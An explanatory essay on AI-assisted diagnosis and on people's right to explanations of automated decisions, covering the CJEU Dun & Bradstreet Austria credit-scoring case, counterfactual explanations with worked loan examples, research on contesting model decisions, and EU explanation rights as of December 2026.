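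The disadvantage is that the doctor may stick to her first answer when it is wrong. In the first experiment by Cohen and colleagues, participants who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident, but only 35.9% of the time when they were most confident. This reluctance to switch protects a confident doctor when she is right, but makes her harder to correct when she is wrong. The delay also uses up much of the time the model was supposed to save.

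A second opinion could come from another model or from a colleague. If two models are each wrong in 10% of cases and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 1% of cases. In most of the other cases with an error, they will disagree, so the doctor will know which cases to check. But 12 rounds of AI review missed an error in a mathematical proof, which suggests that models with similar training may make the same mistakes.

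Asking one model for several diagnoses did not stop radiologists in the Spitzer trial from choosing a wrong diagnosis at the top of the list. When the first of GPT-4's five diagnoses was wrong, they followed it 63.3% of the time if its justification was correct and 80.0% of the time if it was not. Both rates were far higher than for a plain diagnosis. GPT-4 made seven such errors in the list format and five in the plain format, so the cases differed and the format may not explain the whole gap.

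A colleague who examines the patient without seeing the model's answer is more likely to make different mistakes, but her time is expensive. A hospital could ask for her opinion only when the doctor's first diagnosis differs from the model's or when the model's top two probabilities are close. The hospital would still miss cases where the doctor and a confident model make the same mistake.

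## A refused phone contract and the right to an explanation in Europe

Unlike a doctor, who can compare a model's explanation with the patient in front of her, someone whom a company has turned down can compare it only with what she knows about herself. In one Austrian case, that knowledge was enough to show that something was wrong, but the dispute still took years and went to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court.

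In the CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company refused to let a customer, CK, take out or extend a mobile phone contract for €10 a month. It refused because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about how it had assessed her. The firm went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything beyond what it had already told her. It had given her a score and said that it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally. In October 2019, a federal court ruled that this information did not allow her to understand how the firm had reached the score.

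Dun & Bradstreet provided nothing more. When CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling, officials replied that the firm had already done enough. She challenged this in a Vienna court, which saw clear signs that the information the firm had disclosed was false. The disclosed score indicated very good credit, but CK had been refused the contract based on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month.

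If the Vienna court was right, the explanation was unfaithful. "Equal weighting" sounds simple and fair, and CK had reason to doubt it only because the score didn't fit the refusal. If the firm had sent her a mediocre score with the same explanation, she would probably have believed it.

The Vienna court asked an expert what Dun & Bradstreet should disclose. The expert said the firm should disclose the personal data it had used (such as date of birth, address and sex), the formula, the value it had given CK for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert said it should also list the scores it had produced with the same formula in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this. The court then asked the CJEU how much of this EU law required.

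### What the Court required

The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025 that people have a genuine right to an explanation of an automated decision about them. The company must explain concisely and intelligibly "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, so that they can contest the decision. A complicated system doesn't excuse the company from this duty. If the assessment behind the refusal differed from the one Dun & Bradstreet had described to CK, the company had to explain the assessment actually used.

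The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful. But the Court did not adopt the expert's list. It ruled that neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficient explanation, because neither is concise and intelligible. This makes sense for a customer reading a letter, but a short explanation is harder to verify than the formula, which an expert could have used with CK's values to recalculate her score.

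The Court ruled that EU law does not allow Austria's general rule denying people access to information whenever it would reveal a trade secret. A company that claims secrecy must instead show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) adds that the Court does not settle the dispute itself, so the Vienna court had to apply the ruling.

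The Court also suggested that the Vienna court might find it a sufficient explanation to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss legal commentary, calls a good method.

### How software finds a counterfactual

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, use a simple search that works for any model:

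1. Change one input in the applicant's file to a value found elsewhere in the lender's data.
2. Run the model on the changed file.
3. If the decision changes, record the size of the change.
4. Try the other values and inputs, and report the smallest change that worked.

A change of €500 in income is hard to compare with a change of €2,000 in debt, so the software divides each change by the input's standard deviation, which measures how much that input typically varies between applicants.

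Suppose a lender calculates a score as follows and approves anyone with at least 10 points:

score = monthly income / 100 − debt / 400

An applicant earns €2,000 a month and owes €6,000, so her score is 20 − 15 = 5 and the lender refuses her. The standard deviation is €1,000 for income and €4,000 for debt.

| Change to her file | New score | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Income of €2,500 | 25 − 15 = 10 | 500 / 1,000 = 0.5 |
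| Debt of €4,000 | 20 − 10 = 10 | 2,000 / 4,000 = 0.5 |

"You would have got the loan if you had earned €500 more" and "you would have got the loan if you had owed €2,000 less" are both true and describe equally small changes, so the lender can send the applicant either one. A search that changed both inputs at once would find a third answer, €250 more income and €1,000 less debt. This change is smaller than either of the others when measured as a straight-line distance, at 0.35.

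Now suppose the lender's file is wrong and she owes only €3,000. With the correct figure her score would have been 12.5, so she should have got the loan. If the lender tells her that a debt of €4,000 would have been low enough, she will notice the mistake immediately, but if it tells her to earn €500 more, she may spend a year making up for the lender's error.

### An error somewhere nearby

Recourse is advice on how to get a better decision next time. It assumes that the refusal was right and the applicant has to change, whereas contestability assumes that the refusal was wrong and the lender has to change it. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that research on explanations has concentrated on recourse and has rarely spelled out what would count as evidence for overturning a decision.

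They judge a lender by its own standards. It wants to lend to people who will repay, but it can't know in advance who they are, so it sets a cut-off. The right decision on the applicant's data is then:

approve if P(she repays | her data) > cut-off

The lender can misjudge the probability that an applicant will repay because its model is inaccurate or its data are false. Even when the estimate is accurate, the lender can refuse someone who would have repaid.

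The researchers tested explanations on a model trained with 800 German credit records. The model refused one applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved a loan of 1,382. Asking for slightly more money should not make anyone a better risk, so at least one of these decisions is wrong. It could be the approval of the larger loan, in which case the refusal was right.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that this problem is general. In one constructed example, an applicant has a 20% chance of repaying and the cut-off is 50%, so the lender is right to refuse her. The model would wrongly approve a similar applicant whose chance is just over 25%. A counterfactual explanation would reveal the inconsistency, but it would not entitle the first applicant to a loan.

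Feature scores from LIME, which approximates the model around one applicant, can be even weaker evidence. They might show that a higher income lowers her estimated chance of repaying. The estimates must then be wrong for someone like her, but every decision about similar applicants could still be correct. For example, if the cut-off is 50%, an applicant whose estimate is 90% but should be 55% is accepted either way. A third method, Anchors, looks for conditions that almost always lead the model to the same decision. If some people who meet the conditions for a refusal clearly deserve a loan, the model is wrong about somebody, though perhaps not about her.

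| What the evidence can show | Type of evidence |
|---|---|
| The model's estimate is wrong for someone like her | LIME |
| The model's decision is wrong for someone like her | Counterfactuals, Anchors |
| The decision is wrong given her own data | False data, disagreement between equally good models |
| The decision is wrong about her | Evidence that the model did not consider |

The German example is extreme. The researchers chose the closest counterfactual among all the refused applicants, and they had let the model grow until it overfitted its training data. The model was right 68% of the time, slightly less often than if it had called every applicant a good risk, which would have been right about 70% of the time. The logical point holds even if real credit models seldom behave this oddly.

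In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish evidence that is enough to overturn a decision from evidence that is enough to make the company review it, and adopt the second, less demanding standard. By that standard, the applicant who was refused 1,344 but could have had 1,382 has a good case for a review.

### False data and overlooked evidence

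The most straightforward way to challenge a refusal is to show that it relied on false data. If an applicant can prove that she owes €3,000, not €6,000, and the lender's own model would approve her with the correct figure, the lender can defend the refusal only by questioning its own model. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to be able to see the data a company used about them and run the model with different values.

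A counterfactual is an unreliable way to find such errors, as the two answers to the loan applicant showed. Huang and Grote make the same point about a woman whose mortgage lender has recorded her debt-to-income ratio wrongly. They conclude that the lender should simply show her the record and ask if it is correct. In CK's case, the CJEU treated checking the data as separate from explaining the decision, because people already have a right to see and check their personal data, whatever explanation they receive.

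An applicant may also have relevant evidence that the model never considered. In an example from Freiesleben and colleagues, a professor accuses a student of cheating, and the student produces her drafts, handwritten notes and the document's version history. The professor can take this evidence into account, which a model with a fixed set of inputs can't do. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that using more information can't increase the expected number of wrong decisions if the decision-maker uses it as well as possible. In practice, a lender has no model that can estimate how much a letter from a new employer should count, so the applicant has to persuade a person.

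Evidence against a model's explanation is not always evidence against its decision. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan, Yaojun, whom a hospital's model rates as likely to develop chronic fatigue. The counterfactual explanation is that his risk would not have been high if he had eaten meat, presumably because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron, so Huang and Grote argue that the pattern does not apply to him. However, thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and fatigue, so he could still be at high risk even if the explanation is wrong.

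### When equally good models disagree

A lender training a model makes many choices that have little to do with credit, such as which random numbers the training starts from. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people, which researchers call predictive multiplicity.

Suppose a lender trains ten models that differ only in choices of this kind. All ten are about equally accurate, and the lender picks one at random to use. For one applicant, seven of the ten would refuse the loan and three would approve it. Either refusal or approval is right on her data, but nobody knows which.

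| Right decision on her data | Models that are wrong about her |
|---|---|
| Approve | 7 of 10 |
| Refuse | 3 of 10 |

At least three of the ten must be wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues turn this into a general rule:

chance that a model picked at random is wrong about her ≥ the smaller of the two shares

In this case, the chance is at least 30%. If all the models agreed, the minimum would be zero, but they could still all be wrong, for example because they had learned from the same faulty records.

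The 30% is an average over all the models that the lender might have picked, including those that would have approved her. She knows that hers refused, so the 30% is not the chance that her refusal was wrong. If refusal was the right decision, her model was correct and the three that would have approved her were wrong. She can't tell from the split which row of the table she is in.

The lender can't justify the refusal by citing its model's accuracy, because three equally accurate models would have given her the loan. It needs another reason to prefer the model it used, or it should have someone look at her case.

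The reason for a split also matters. If the cut-off is 80% and the ten estimates all lie between 78% and 82%, the models consistently rate her as borderline. If the estimates range from 40% to 95%, the models have probably learned little about people like her, and further evidence from her could be especially useful.

Freiesleben and colleagues want companies to tell people how much such models disagree about them. The company would have to draw the models at random from all those it could reasonably have used, without looking at the applicant's file. Otherwise, it could choose ten near-copies that always agree. It would also need a fair number of models. If 30% of all possible models would approve her and the company drew only three from the process above, the share of models in the minority would average 21% instead of 30%, because all three would often agree by chance. Training and checking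 many models also costs money.

### The case for counterfactuals

Some philosophers reject a right to explanation because explanations cost institutions too much, because laypeople can't use them, or because they fail to identify what made the difference to a decision. Huang and Grote think that counterfactuals partly avoid all three objections. A computer can find a counterfactual at little expense to the institution, without access to the model's internals. Between the ages of five and twelve, children learn to reason about what might have been, so most adults can follow a counterfactual. Under certain conditions, it can also identify what made the difference to a decision.

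Counterfactuals are strongest as evidence of discrimination, a use that Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside. "You would have been offered an interview if you had been white" may be enough on its own to demand a review, even if race was only a minor influence or a smaller change to something else would also have led to an interview.

In other cases, people need more. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder. Employers rejected him for low-skilled service jobs after he took personality tests. He would have to know that a better test result would have got him an interview, and also show that his illness had lowered his result and was irrelevant to the work.

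The main difficulty is still that the company chooses which true counterfactual to disclose. An employer could tell Behm that he would have got the job with a PhD. A full list of counterfactuals is impractical because traits can matter in combination. A model might reject a non-white woman who would have succeeded as a white man, but not as a white woman or as a man of her own race. Three yes-or-no traits can be changed in seven combinations, and ten in 1,023.

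Huang and Grote would therefore let each person run the model a limited number of times with changes they choose, helped by a caseworker who knows the law and the model. Without the limit, someone could reconstruct the model or infer private information from it. Huang and Grote accept that caseworkers would make the system more expensive, which gives up part of the original argument for counterfactuals.

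The CJEU suggested telling CK how different data would have changed the result, but it did not specify who should choose which data to change. Dun & Bradstreet could choose a change that reveals nothing useful, whereas CK could ask what would have happened if she had lived at another address or been a man. Anyone with access to the system can also check the answer by running the system again with the changed data, but they cannot check a vague phrase such as "equal weighting" this way.

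### The objection that such explanations are insincere

The legal scholars Boris Babic and Glenn Cohen make a more fundamental objection in a 2023 Minnesota Law Review article, which describes explainable AI as a "bait and switch". They argue that the public wants the actual reasons for a decision but receives a story that a second program produced afterwards. Such explanations are insincere by design, because the program is built to find something that fits the decision, whatever led to it. Similarly, a manager might reject a candidate on a hunch and then ask an assistant to find a respectable reason in the candidate's CV. Even if the assistant found a real weakness, a rejection letter citing it would misrepresent how the manager decided.

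This objection is serious for a method such as LIME, whose simplified model can misdescribe the real one, but less so for a counterfactual. "You would have got the loan with €500 more income" describes only what the model would have decided, not the steps it would have gone through. The statement is true if the lender has run the model with that income and the model approved the loan.

But the applicant will probably take the explanation as the reason for the refusal. The lender knows this and can choose, from many true statements, the one least likely to cause trouble. A more faithful explanation method would not fix this insincerity, which comes from the lender's choice. Letting the applicant choose the questions would help more.

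Babic and Cohen prefer interpretable models when they are accurate enough, and would rather admit that a model is opaque than disguise its opacity. An interpretable model removes part of the problem. The loan formula above is simple enough to print in the refusal letter, so the applicant could see that income and debt both counted and work out every counterfactual herself. If the lender printed only one counterfactual instead, she would be no better off than with an opaque model.

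### European explanation rights in December 2026

Three EU laws now give people some right to an explanation, and they cover different decisions.

| Law | Decisions covered | Date of application |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Fully automated decisions with serious effects | May 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | 20 November 2026 |
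| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on high-risk AI systems, even if a person makes them | 2 August 2026 on paper, probably 2 December 2027 in practice |

CK relied on the GDPR. Article 15 gives people the right to information about fully automated decisions, and Article 22 lets them demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the result. The CJEU had ruled in 2023, in a case about the German firm SCHUFA, that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. CK could therefore demand an explanation from Dun & Bradstreet, although it was the phone company that had refused her. The ruling also made it harder for companies to avoid these rules by having an employee sign off every score.

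Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to the stronger kinds of evidence. Their argument is convincing for personal data, which people can clearly ask to see, and for new evidence, since people have a right to express their point of view. It is less convincing for predictive multiplicity, because the CJEU requires the company to explain the procedure it actually applied, and that requirement is hard to extend to nine models it never used.

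The revised Consumer Credit Directive does not require the decision to be fully automated. Under the Dutch draft rules, consumers can ask for an explanation of the assessment and a review of the decision, according to Mondaq's *Implementation Decree CCD II And Consultation On The Commission Rules*. Legal 500's *Consumer Credit Directive II (CCD2)* (2026) reports that the directive also covers loans under €200 and some instalment plans. Austria's version took effect on the same day and restricts automated decisions, according to Fellner Wratzfeld & Partners' *The Consumer Credit Amendment Act* (2026). A contract like CK's might count as credit if part of the €10 paid off a handset, but probably not if it paid only for calls and data. Existing contracts mostly stay under the old rules, caleaeuropeana.ro's *Noi norme europene pentru creditele de consum se aplică din 20 noiembrie* (2026) reports.

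Article 86 of the AI Act is broader in another way: it is not limited to credit. The explanation must cover the AI system's role in a decision that seriously affects the person. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a compliance guide, says the article applies even when a human is involved in the decision and gives its starting date as 2 August 2026.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026, so that date needs a qualification. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act as a whole became applicable on 2 August, but the amendments postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. For systems used in areas such as employment and essential services, those sections now apply from 2 December 2027. The delay does not formally affect Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the postponed sections include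 the rules that determine which systems are high-risk.

Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* confirms that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness are in the high-risk category. An applicant could argue that she already has a right to an explanation because the AI Act lists these systems. A lender could reply that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. The lender's reading seems more likely to prevail, so someone refused credit in December 2026 would be safer relying on the GDPR or the new credit rules.
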